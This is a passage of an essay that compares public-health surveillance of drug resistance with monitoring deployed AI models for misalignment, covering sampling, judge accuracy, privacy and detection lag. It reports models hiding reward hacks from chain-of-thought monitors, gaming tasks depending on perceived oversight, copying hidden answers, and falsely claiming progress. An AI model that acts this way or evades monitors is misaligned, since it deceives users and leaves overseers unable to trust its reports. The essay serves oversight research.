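| Random | The rate across all sampled traffic, with a margin of error | The rate of very rare failures, unless the sample is huge |
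| Risk-weighted | Rates in risky uses, and the overall rate after correction | Failures in a use that nobody thought risky and the sample left out |
| Sentinel | Trends at the chosen sites | The overall rate, or failures that begin elsewhere |

Risk-weighted sampling works only if we can guess where new problems will appear. Hicks, Kissler and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted surveillance strategies for efficient detection of novel antibiotic resistance variants*, tested such guesses on five collections of gonorrhoea isolates from the United States, Australia, Europe, Japan and New Zealand. They simulated picking isolates one at a time until they found a rare genetic variant. Spreading the sample evenly over patients' sex, sexual behaviour or region worked no better than picking at random. Concentrating on people who had recently had sex overseas found two variants sooner, but a third occurred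 only in people who had not.

Traits of the bacteria were more useful than traits of the patients for choosing which isolates to test. Isolates already resistant to ciprofloxacin, once a standard treatment, were more likely to resist the drugs that replaced it, so sampling only those isolates found the newer resistance sooner. By analogy, sessions in which a judge has already flagged one failure might be a better place to look for unfamiliar failures than the sessions of any particular group of users. A developer could test this on old logs by checking whether sampling only flagged sessions would have found past failures sooner than random sampling.

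### A sentinel programme that changed treatment

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project (GISP) in 1986 to track drug resistance in gonorrhoea. *Neisseria gonorrhoeae Antimicrobial Susceptibility Surveillance*, by Kirkcaldy, Harvey and colleagues, describes its design in 2014. Each month, clinics at 27 sites took samples from up to the first 25 men with gonorrhoea of the urethra, which limited each site to 300 isolates a year. Five regional laboratories tested the 5,093 isolates collected that year, equal to about 1.5% of the 350,062 gonorrhoea cases reported nationally.

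Taking the first 25 men in order stops staff from picking the patients who look most interesting. The clinics sample men because urethral infections usually cause symptoms in men, who then come in for treatment. GISP has kept the same procedure since it began collecting data in 1987, so a change in the results is unlikely to come from a change in who was tested.

CDC designed GISP to favour ports of entry and transit hubs rather than to represent the whole country, because resistant strains have often arrived from abroad, especially East Asia. In 2014 the West accounted for 40% of the isolates but only about 25% of reported cases among men, while the South accounted for 23% of the isolates and 41% of the cases. Kirkcaldy and colleagues see this imbalance as a strength for detecting new resistance early, but acknowledge that it may exaggerate the national rate of resistance.

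In 2007 the programme's data led CDC to stop recommending fluoroquinolones, the class of drugs that includes ciprofloxacin, for gonorrhoea. Fewer than 1% of isolates were resistant until 2001, but the share reached 6.8% in 2004 and 13.3% in the first half of 2006. CDC generally stopped recommending a drug in a place or group once resistance passed 5%, so that every recommended treatment could be expected to cure more than 95% of infections.

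CDC withdrew its recommendation of the drugs in stages. It began in 2000 with infections acquired in Asia or the Pacific, including Hawaii, and added California in 2002 and men who have sex with men in 2004. By the first half of 2006, resistance had reached 5.1% even among heterosexual men outside Hawaii and California, and CDC extended the withdrawal to everyone. If CDC had relied on a single national figure, it would have taken the first steps later, since national resistance was only 2.2% in 2002. It would also have missed sudden local changes, such as the rise in resistance among heterosexual men in Philadelphia from 1.2% to 26.6% between 2004 and 2006.

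Similarly, an AI developer could set a threshold for each important use of its model and, when a use crosses its threshold, act on that use first, for example by turning off file deletion for agents while leaving chat unchanged. A threshold of 5% would be far too high for most misalignment. But a figure agreed beforehand, with a reason for it, would be the kind of threshold that participants in the NIST workshops wanted.

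CDC does not always wait for the threshold. The share of isolates with reduced susceptibility to cefixime rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 1.4% in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 CDC removed the drug from its first-choice treatment because it feared that continued use would speed up resistance to the related drug ceftriaxone, the last dependable option. However, sentinel sites can detect only the failures that their laboratories test for. CDC's *Gonococcal Isolate Surveillance Project (GISP) Profiles* records that the programme stopped testing cefixime in 2007 and resumed only in 2009, so it had a gap in its data during the rise.

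The original design also left out women and infections of the throat and rectum, which some sites added from 2017. In 2024 CDC merged GISP into a wider programme. CDC's *Combatting Antimicrobial Resistant Gonorrhea and Other STIs (CARGOS)* lists throat sampling and continued sampling of men's urethral infections among the programme's required activities. Health departments can also add groups in which resistance is likely. This design keeps a stable core to preserve the trend and adds a flexible part that can follow new risks.

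### What chosen sites miss

In *Sentinel Surveillance*, Schrag, Zell and colleagues (2002) measured how much information is lost when only a few sites are monitored. Using nearly complete records of severe pneumococcal infections in parts of eight US states, they worked out what they would have found with every possible group of five laboratories in each area.

The small groups were good at detecting large trends. Where penicillin resistance had risen clearly between 1996 and 1998, more than 90% of the groups showed a rise. They were less reliable for estimating the level of resistance. In the Tennessee area, 35% of isolates were not fully susceptible to penicillin, but the groups' estimates ranged from 14% to 57% because laboratories in the same area differed greatly.

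Groups of five laboratories were worst at detecting new resistance. In 1998 only seven isolates across all the areas showed reduced susceptibility to newer fluoroquinolones, and each came from a different hospital. In most of the affected areas, only about 40% of the possible groups included a laboratory with such an isolate. The groups were random, whereas GISP picks places where resistance has tended to arrive first. Sentinel sites can therefore give early warning if past experience shows where to put them, but there is much less experience of this kind with AI.

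The sampling problem is more serious when sites send in the results of whatever tests their doctors ordered. In its 2025 report on GLASS, WHO compared the share of each country's infections covered by surveillance with the typical level of resistance the country reported. Countries with less coverage reported markedly more resistance, with a correlation of −0.74 (−1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship).

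WHO gives two explanations for why countries with less surveillance report more resistance. Both may be true, and the correlation alone cannot separate them. These countries may really have more resistance, because weak health systems also struggle to prevent infections and to prescribe the right drugs. Or their figures may be too high because the data come from a few large specialist hospitals, whose patients are severely ill and have often already had treatment that failed.

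Evidence from Cambodia and Indonesia supports the second explanation in those countries. In Cambodia, officials interviewed for *The barriers and facilitators of implementing a national laboratory-based AMR surveillance system* reported that many doctors request a test only after the first antibiotic has failed. *Laboratory-based versus population-based surveillance of antimicrobial resistance to inform empirical treatment* compared routine results from Indonesia with results from all patients who met set criteria. The results differed so much, especially for outpatients, that the researchers judged the routine ones unsuitable for guiding prescriptions.

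In England, by contrast, *Routine laboratory surveillance of antimicrobial resistance in community-acquired urinary tract infections* found that routine data overestimated resistance only slightly, and recommended against large-scale sentinel surveillance. The bias varies between countries, so each has to measure its own by testing a properly chosen sample alongside the routine one.

A developer that studied only conversations its users had complained about would tend to overestimate how often its model fails, just as a hospital that tests only after treatment fails would tend to overestimate resistance. Transcripts gathered from social media have a similar bias. If one developer reports failures in 5% of the transcripts it reviewed and another in 0.01%, the first may have the worse model or may have looked only at complaints. A modest random sample of each developer's conversations would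 help distinguish between these explanations.

### How many transcripts to read

Let *p* be the share of conversations that contain a certain failure, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *n* the number of conversations in a random sample. The chance that any one conversation is a case and the judge catches it is *ps*. The chance that this happens in none of them is (1 − *ps*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one case is

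1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

If the failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a perfect judge needs about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. A judge with 80% sensitivity needs about 37,400. A failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many transcripts, so the failure's rarity usually matters far more than the judge's quality.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a developer finds no cases in *n* transcripts. By the rule of three, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of finding no case of a rare failure with rate *p* is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if 30,000 transcripts contain no case, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. With the judge that catches 80% of cases, the limit is 3/(0.8 × 30,000), or 1 in 8,000.

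Even a low failure rate means many cases on a large service, so it may be more useful to ask how many people a new failure will affect before somebody detects it. *Surveillance to maintain the sensitivity of genotype-based antibiotic resistance diagnostics* (Hicks, Kissler and colleagues, 2019) answers this for new resistance that a genetic test misses. If laboratories fully test a random fraction *f* of infections, the chance of detecting the new variant by its *N*th case is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. Testing 3% gives a 95% chance of detection by the 100th case. For gonorrhoea in the United States, that would have required 16,669 tests in 2017, more than three times the number of samples GISP collected in 2014.

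On a service with 100 million conversations, the same protection would require 3 million transcripts, or about 3.7 million with the judge that catches 80% of cases. The 30,000 transcripts from the earlier example are 0.03% of the traffic, so the chance of detection would reach 95% only after about 10,000 cases. If a fraction *f* of conversations is sampled, the first detection comes after 1/*f* cases on average, so doubling the sample halves the number of people affected before detection. Hicks and colleagues suggest choosing the fraction that minimises the combined cost of testing and failed treatments. For AI, this would favour reading a large share of sessions in which one failure could do great damage and a small share of casual chat.

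These formulas assume that the sampled conversations are unrelated. In practice, thousands may come from one business customer whose standing instructions trigger a failure in all of them or in none. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sampled conversations per customer and *ρ* measures how alike a customer's conversations are in whether they show the failure, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

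A sample of 30,000 transcripts, with 100 from each of 300 customers, carries about as much information as 2,750 unrelated transcripts if *ρ* is only 0.1. If none of the 30,000 contains a case, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 900. If *ρ* is 1, the sample carries only as much information as 300 unrelated transcripts.

Related bacteria cause the same problem, since many isolates may descend from one recent ancestor. In a 2020 study, Hicks and colleagues took one isolate from each family of close relatives before taking a second from any. This usually found rare variants sooner than random sampling, because it avoided repeatedly testing one large, harmless family. It did worse than random sampling in one collection, where every isolate with the variant belonged to a large family in which most members lacked it. A developer could similarly limit the number of transcripts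 from each customer or template, much as GISP limits the number of isolates from each site. It would then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate, and keep some random sampling in case a large group contains a rare failure.

### Why most flags can be false

After a judge flags a case, somebody still has to recognise it among the false alarms. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity screens 10 million of them. The judge flags 90 of the 100 true cases, along with 0.1% of the other conversations, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 0.9% of the flags are real (the positive predictive value). If a person needs five minutes for each flag, checking them all takes about 840 hours.

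A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first judge, examines only the flagged conversations and makes unrelated mistakes. It confirms 81 of the 90 true cases and repeats only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining 91 flags are real and a person can read them in a day. However, the two checks together find 81% of cases instead of 90%.

The benefit shrinks quickly if both checks wrongly flag the same conversations. In the table, the second check still confirms 81 true cases, but it also confirms a growing share of the first judge's false alarms.

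| Share of false alarms that the second check repeats | False flags left | Share of remaining flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent mistakes) | 10 | 89% |
| 1% | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |

AI judges can make the same mistakes, so a second check that uses different evidence is better than another judge reading the same transcript. For an unauthorised deletion, a simple program could check the file system's records to see whether the file existed before the session and is now gone. A false statement in a chat may leave no such record, so a person may have to do the second check.

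Sampling from riskier uses also raises the share of flags that are real. If the failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 agent sessions, the original judge reading 10,000 of them would flag 9 of the 10 true cases and about 10 harmless sessions, so almost half its flags would be real. A judge's accuracy in one kind of use is therefore a poor guide to the share of its flags that will be real in another.

### Where to look in deployed AI

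A random sample of ordinary traffic is the best foundation because it is the only one of these sources that directly gives an overall rate. But it represents only the traffic it is drawn from. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, for example, left out business accounts, so a sample of any size would have missed a failure that occurred only in those accounts.

A developer can also take extra samples from high-stakes uses, such as agents that can move money or chatbots that advise patients. Even a single case in these uses may justify action, so it makes sense to read a large share of the sessions. But they can be hard to identify. A conversation that begins as help with an essay may turn into a discussion of suicide, and a classifier for sensitive conversations will miss some of these.

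Early-access users, who receive a model before its general release, resemble the ports of entry in GISP because they meet new failures first. If they have a million conversations, a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 would happen about 100 times while the developer could still hold the model back. But people who volunteer to try new models are probably more skilled and more forgiving than the average user. Few of their conversations may resemble those of a lonely teenager who relies on a chatbot for advice, so a developer that finds no problems in them learns little about such users.

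A developer's own staff are another convenient sentinel site, since the company controls the systems they use and can record entire sessions. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes such a programme at OpenAI, in which an AI monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic and reviews agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end. It examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session triggered an alert at the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them while staff were deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour.

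This is close to complete sampling, and it shows that a developer can examine agents' work on a large scale. If the total was 20 million sessions, there was roughly one moderate alert for every 20,000. This differs from the rate of misalignment because it includes alerts that staff provoked and counts alerts instead of confirmed cases. For the most severe level, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 7 million, but only if the sessions were unrelated and the monitor missed nothing. Programmers at one company do many similar tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many real cases its monitor misses. The figures also provide little information about uses of the models other than programming.

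A developer can also send a fixed set of test prompts to the live product every day. Because the prompts never change, a shift in the answers points to a change in the model, the software around it or the judge. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 answers a day and about 1% normally show a certain failure. The daily count will mostly fall between 4 and 16. A jump to 3%, or 30 failures, would stand out at once, whereas a rise to 1.3% would take many days to confirm.

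Such prompts are cheap to run and expose no user's data, and outsiders can send them too. But repeating them reveals little about the rest of the traffic, just as 100 conversations from one customer reveal less than 100 from different customers. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a steady result on fixed prompts cannot replace samples from real use.

### Reading conversations without exposing users

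People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and may stop if they expect strangers to read their conversations. One compromise, which OpenAI uses for its own staff, is to let an AI monitor read everything and show human reviewers only the suspicious sessions. If this were applied to the public, both the intrusion on privacy and the reviewers' workload would depend on the false alarm rate. With the single judge described above, reviewers would read the conversations of about 10,000 people who had experienced no failure to find 90 who had. An independent second check would reduce the 10,000 to about 10.

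Other methods show people only a summary of many conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. A model first describes each conversation, for example by its topic. The system converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar for similar descriptions, and uses them to group the descriptions into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, with instructions to leave out private information, and the system arranges the clusters into broader categories. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

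Summaries of this kind work well for common patterns. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) sorted Claude conversations by occupation and found that classifying whole clusters gave similar results to classifying conversations one by one. But a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about once in the run that cost $48.81, and one conversation cannot form a cluster. To protect privacy, the system also hides groups below a minimum size. A run on 10 million conversations would include about 100 cases and cost around $4,900 at the same rate. Even then, the cases would form a visible group only if the descriptions mentioned the misbehaviour. If they covered only the topic, a conversation in which the model lied about a tax form would be grouped with all the other conversations about tax.

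Summaries don't fully guarantee privacy either, since a model may include a private detail in one. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for such leaks. According to *Urania* (2025), earlier systems for summarising conversations offer no formal guarantee. *Urania* provides one through differential privacy, which in its simplest form means that adding or removing any single conversation can multiply the chance of a given report by at most e^*ε*. The developer chooses *ε*, and a smaller value means stricter privacy. *Urania* achieves its guarantee partly by publishing only keywords that several conversations share.

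Differential privacy makes it almost impossible to detect an isolated case. If *ε* is 1, one case can multiply the probability that a report mentions a failure by at most about 2.7. Suppose a report would mention the failure by mistake 1% of the time when no case had occurred. With one real case in the data, it could mention the failure at most 2.7% of the time, so a reader would learn very little from a mention. The limit loosens rapidly as cases accumulate, and a failure present in 100 conversations can show up clearly. Differential privacy is suitable for tracking widespread failures, but not for finding the first case of a catastrophic one.

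A developer could use aggregates for most of its traffic and reserve close reading for people who have agreed to it, such as staff and early-access users, and for conversations that two different checks have flagged. But people who know that someone may read their conversations will probably avoid sensitive subjects, so the developer would still depend on aggregates and well-checked flags from everyone else to notice failures in, for example, advice about abuse or debt.

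## Finding failures that no one has defined

A search based on a case definition finds only the failures that the definition describes. An AI judge told to look for unauthorised deletions will miss an agent that invents customer reviews, however well it detects deletions. Microbiologists face the same problem with new kinds of resistance, and they overcome it by starting from an unexpected effect and looking for its cause.

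### From an odd result to a new mechanism

Growth tests suit this approach because they show whether a drug stops a microbe, whatever the reason. Bacteria with a resistance gene that nobody has described still grow close to the antibiotic disc, whereas a genetic test for known genes would miss them. But a growth test doesn't show that the cause is new, so someone has to notice the odd result and investigate.

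Greece does this on a national scale. Its surveillance network has collected hospitals' routine test results electronically since 1995. *Eight-year trends in the relative isolation frequency and antimicrobial susceptibility* (Polemis, Tryfinopoulou and colleagues, 2020) describes the early-warning system that supplements the network. In the 2000s, a hospital laboratory that saw certain new or important patterns of resistance had to report them immediately to the hospital's infection control committee and the national disease control centre, and send the isolates to a reference laboratory for further testing.

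The main concern was resistance to carbapenems, powerful antibiotics that include meropenem and imipenem. Some bacteria make enzymes that destroy these drugs. Through the alerts, Greek authorities identified bacteria that produced the enzyme VIM and later others that produced KPC. In the 2010s, a national action plan and new legislation set out how hospitals should send important isolates to national centres. The centres then detected the arrival of two more enzymes, NDM and OXA-48.

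The combination of drugs that fail can hint at the cause. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the loss of a certain pore in the cell's outer membrane causes resistance only to imipenem, while strains that produce VIM commonly resist several kinds of drug. A laboratory can therefore notice an unusual combination even if each result is common on its own.

Polemis and colleagues, who help to run this system, also describe a failure. NDM appeared in 2011 and caused a long outbreak at a university hospital in north-western Greece, but investigators identified it as the cause only in retrospect. Its arrival was not visible in the national resistance rate. From 2010 to 2013, between 80% and 82% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* isolates from intensive care were not fully susceptible to meropenem. KPC was already widespread, so another enzyme with a similar effect could spread with hardly any change in the figure.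 *Carbapenem-Resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae in Romania and South-Eastern Europe* cites a survey of 480 isolates that eight Greek hospitals collected between 2013 and 2016. All had enzymes of the class that includes VIM and NDM, and 71% carried NDM.

A common failure can hide a new one in AI too. Suppose coding agents often misread test results and wrongly claim that their work passes all tests. If a new model starts making the same false claim after secretly altering the tests, the number of false claims may barely change. Somebody has to examine individual cases to discover the new cause.

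Microbiologists increasingly compare bacterial isolates by sequencing their DNA, which shows which genes each isolate carries and how closely it is related to others. The fewer differences between two isolates, the more recently they probably shared an ancestor, so near-identical isolates from several hospitals suggest that a strain is spreading. *Surveillance of antibiotic-resistant bacteria integrating whole genome sequencing and epidemiological information* (Reichert, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 publications on surveillance systems that use sequencing. The systems used different limits for how much isolates could differ and still belong to one cluster. For *K. pneumoniae*, the limit was 3 differences in one Indian system and 151 in one from Singapore. Many systems also collected too little information about patients to work out how a strain had spread.

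Laboratories can't sequence everything, so *Innovations in genomic antimicrobial resistance surveillance* (Wheeler, Price et al., 2023) recommends prioritising rare patterns of resistance and infections in which treatment failed, because these are more likely to involve an unknown mechanism. It also recommends archiving environmental samples so that they can be analysed with future methods. Old samples can show how long a newly discovered gene has been spreading unnoticed, as they did for mcr-1, which protects bacteria against the drug colistin.

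### Starting from users' reactions

A conversation that leaves the user upset is roughly equivalent to a treatment that failed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses such conversations to look for failures that nobody has defined. The method has four steps:

1. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow this, and pick out those in which the user's mood worsens.
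2. For each one, the judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might explain the change. It describes what went wrong and quotes the evidence.
3. The judge scores the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe).
4. AI models group similar findings and summarise each group.

The judges receive no list of failure modes to look for. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT assumed the user wanted to delete entire rows, and supplied code that did so without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. Before the user reported this, a judge would have had difficulty telling the code was wrong.

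In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't work that way. The user waited for hours, increasingly frustrated, before ChatGPT admitted this. The judge could infer the failure from contradictions between ChatGPT's statements, without knowing in advance what the product could do.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore useful but fairly weak evidence of misalignment. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the 5,000 in which the mood worsened would contain 100 violations and the other 95,000 would contain 950. Reading only the first group would roughly halve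 the work needed to find each violation but miss about 90% of them. The method is therefore unsuitable for counting failures, but researchers can still use it to discover new ones, because a few clear cases may be enough to reveal a failure mode.

Sheahan also tested which models make good judges. The test set combined real conversations with ones in which people had deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and it contained more problems than ordinary traffic does. GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1, a model OpenAI had released about a year earlier. The more capable judges gave severity scores closer to those of human experts. They also struck a better balance between finding real problems and avoiding false alarms, mainly because they found more of the problems. Some of the replies came from GPT-5 itself, so the usual worry about models judging their own family applies. If judges keep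 improving, developers could also discover old failures by rechecking stored conversations, as microbiologists retest archived samples.

Sheahan also checked the grouped findings against known differences between models. GPT-5 had more problems with its conversational tone than GPT-4o, which fits public complaints that it was less warm, and it made fewer untrue statements. The judges found that GPT-5.1 was more honest than GPT-5 and better at following instructions, in line with OpenAI's internal tests. Like a control strain in a laboratory, this check shows that the method can recover known differences, but it does not show how many unknown failures the method misses.

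Some failures will almost certainly go undetected because they please the user. A chatbot that flatters people or confirms a false belief may leave them happier. Other failures harm someone outside the conversation. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the messages described the user as distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". It would probably have missed the same request from a scammer who seemed calm.

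Other failures leave no trace in the text. A user who follows bad tax advice may discover the mistake a year later and never mention it to the chatbot. In "calculator hacking", users had little reason to suspect that the model was only pretending to search. An agent that works alone for hours also has no user whose mood might reveal a failure.

### Comparing what models do

For agents, developers can look for unusual actions instead of unhappy users. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agent runs, such as runs by several models on the same tasks. A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, omitting project-specific details. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

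For each group, the tool calculates how much more common its actions are at a given point on the map than those of other groups:

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

A person then inspects the areas where the difference is large and decides whether the behaviour is a problem, so the tool works without a definition of misbehaviour.

Zhong and colleagues used it to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, often copied the original code from the project's stored history. After the organisers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models each lost about 12 percentage points.

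An AI judge might well have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an example of the same trick from another test, it described the action as "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report that explained what to look for. In three collections of runs, a reviewer using their tool had to inspect between 1 and 4 actions on average to reach the first case of cheating, compared with between 6 and 91 when choosing actions at random.

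Once people have found a new failure mode, they can write a case definition and give it to a judge, but this can make the judge less accurate. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several judges. The weaker judges improved, but GPT-5.4-mini went from catching 86% of the cheating to catching 58%, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of innocent runs. The researchers suspect that the examples made it miss other kinds of cheating. A laboratory should therefore retest a judge on both old and new failure modes whenever it adds one.

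The tool needs at least two comparable groups, loses its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often, and can miss a single case because one case does not form a visible cluster. The researchers tested it on benchmarks, where agents do similar tasks under controlled conditions. In deployment, the natural comparison would be between a new model and its predecessor on similar requests. This might well have exposed calculator hacking, because using a web browser to do sums is a distinctive action, but nobody has shown that the method works on traffic as varied as that in deployment.

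Other tools learn what a normal run looks like and flag departures from it. Many look for an unusual overall pattern, such as an agent repeating the same steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that omissions barely change this pattern, because an agent that skips a safety check still produces ordinary text and uses its tools normally. The paper instead compares each step with a reference built from successful runs, which requires the developer to know which runs succeeded. AI judges may not identify these reliably. The paper cites a study of agents that wrongly reported success, in which no combination of five judges and five sets of instructions scored above 0.65 at telling such runs from real successes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

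Some tools flag an anomaly and then describe it in free text instead of choosing from fixed labels. One version of *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of cooperating agents, does this to capture new types of failure. The descriptions are less consistent than fixed labels, so someone has to group them afterwards. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) turns records of failures into explanations and then sorts these into recurring categories. It warns that the explanations may be plausible but wrong, and that the same failures can reasonably be grouped in different ways.

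People still find failures that automated checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, which had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These prevented none of the new kinds of failure, although they stopped 87% from happening again. The best detector was a person reading the system's output. A typical danger was a confident report of a crisis that did not exist, produced even though every component had worked correctly. This evidence comes from a single system, but it illustrates why checks for known failures can give a false sense of security.

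| Approach | What it needs | What it has found | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions | Conversations in which users respond to the failure | Destructive code, invented progress reports | Failures that please users or harm other people |
| Comparing groups of runs | At least two comparable groups and a human reviewer | Copying of hidden answers in Commit0 | Single cases, and failures common to all groups |
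| Looking for runs with an odd shape | Records of normal runs | Loops and repeated steps | Omissions that look like ordinary work |
| People reading outputs | Time, and knowledge of what the system should do | New failures that automatic checks had passed | Rare failures in large volumes of traffic |

Developers can also look for unknown failures without relying on records of ordinary use. One method is to use an automated auditing agent, a model that invents situations to try to provoke another model into misbehaving. It can explore far more situations than human testers can, but the other model may recognise that it is being tested. Developers can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In principle, this could reveal a failure that leaves no trace in the text, but outsiders cannot do it with hosted models because they lack access to the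 weights.

A sensible programme would combine several of these approaches and also have people read some randomly chosen transcripts. Random selection gives every real failure some chance of reaching a human reader. Li and colleagues show that their limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure still holds with an imperfect judge, but only under this condition. Otherwise the judge could miss an entire category indefinitely. In their experiment with coding sessions, one version of this approach reduced the number of sessions that needed a fully reliable label from 3,045 to 896, but the judge had to process 8,943 sessions.

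When one of these methods turns up something odd, someone has to establish what it is, as a reference laboratory would. *why do models task game* is an example of this "model forensics", investigating why models sometimes satisfy the letter of a task while ignoring its purpose. It found that for one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the behaviour depended on whether the model believed it was under oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it expected points for partial success. This points to a more calculated cause than a crude habit or an honest misunderstanding of what the user wants, and clearer instructions alone might not fix it.

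The investigators also have to decide whether a failure is new. Grouping failures by similarity requires an arbitrary cut-off, as grouping DNA sequences does. Li and colleagues suggest the more practical rule of counting a failure as new if existing fixes would not prevent it. Under this rule, two false claims about test results would count as different failures if one came from misreading the results and the other from altering the tests.

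### Training away the warning signs

All these methods become less reliable if the developer trains the model to avoid triggering them. The clearest example comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, describes this reasoning as a promising place to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Models sometimes describe such shortcuts openly. If the developer penalises the model when this happens, it can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

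Google found evidence of this in a small training run that was not part of any released model and had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

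If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks at the end, so the reasoning remained useful, but it became a misleading measure of the trend. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

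Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the problem extends beyond written reasoning. Suppose a model gains 10 points by breaking a safety rule and loses 50 if a monitor catches it. Breaking the rule raises the model's average score whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five (10/50). Training can therefore reward a model for evading the monitor, and more training may make it better at this. A better monitor helps, but Baum expects a contest in which a sufficiently capable model may need to evade the monitor only once to cause major harm. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, and how often it applies depends on how much a model gains from breaking rules and how well the monitor works.

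The same could happen with users' moods. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI uses worsening mood only to choose conversations for closer inspection and does not train models to improve it. If it did, ChatGPT might learn to calm users down with flattery or false reassurance. Fewer users would be upset while the misalignment continued, and OpenAI could no longer use worsening mood to find it.

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay on this danger, says that developers should never train a model on the signal that reveals its misbehaviour. This rule is difficult to follow completely, because developers look for failures to fix them, and any fix may change how visible the remaining failures are. At a minimum, a developer can keep one independent measure out of training and check whether it agrees with the others. Google could tell that its model was hiding hacks because it had examined the solutions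 as well as the reasoning.

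## Measuring and cutting the delay before action

A failure keeps harming people until somebody stops it, so a developer needs to know how long each step of its response takes. The delay has six stages:

1. **First occurrence.** The model misbehaves in the new way for the first time.
2. **First sampled case.** A transcript showing the failure enters the sample. The wait depends on how rare the failure is and how much the developer samples.
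3. **Alarm.** A judge, a user or a statistical rule draws attention to it.
4. **Confirmation.** People establish that the failure is real and find its cause.
5. **Notice to others.** The investigators tell those who can act and those at risk.
6. **Action.** Somebody withdraws the model, restricts it or repairs it.

The detection lag is the time from the first occurrence of a new form of misalignment to its recognition by someone able to act on it. A developer that knows only the total lag can easily spend money on shortening the wrong stage. If a warning sits unread for a month, doubling the sample barely shortens the lag. The date of the first occurrence is the hardest to establish, and is usually found only when someone searches old records.

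### A resistance gene that went unnoticed for decades

Doctors largely gave up colistin, an old antibiotic, because it can damage the kidneys and nerves. They now use it again as a last resort against infections that resist other drugs, and farmers in Europe and Asia have given it to animals for decades. Resistance to it spread undetected, as Webb, Angulo and colleagues (2017) recount in *Illustrative examples of probable transfer of resistance determinants from food animals*.

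Until November 2015, microbiologists attributed colistin resistance to mutations in a bacterium's chromosome, which should pass only to its descendants. Researchers in China then described mcr-1, a resistance gene on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, even across species. They had found it in bacteria collected from patients, meat and farm animals between 2011 and 2014.

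Laboratories around the world immediately searched their stored isolates and genome databases, and by September 2016 they had found the gene on several continents. A sick calf in France had carried it in 2005, and a child in a Vietnamese hospital had carried it in 2008. The oldest examples were three *E. coli* isolates from Chinese chickens of the 1980s, which puts the detection lag at about 30 years. However, the searches found no carriers from the following two decades, and the gene's share among Chinese isolates began to rise only in 2009. Measured from 2009, the lag was about six years.

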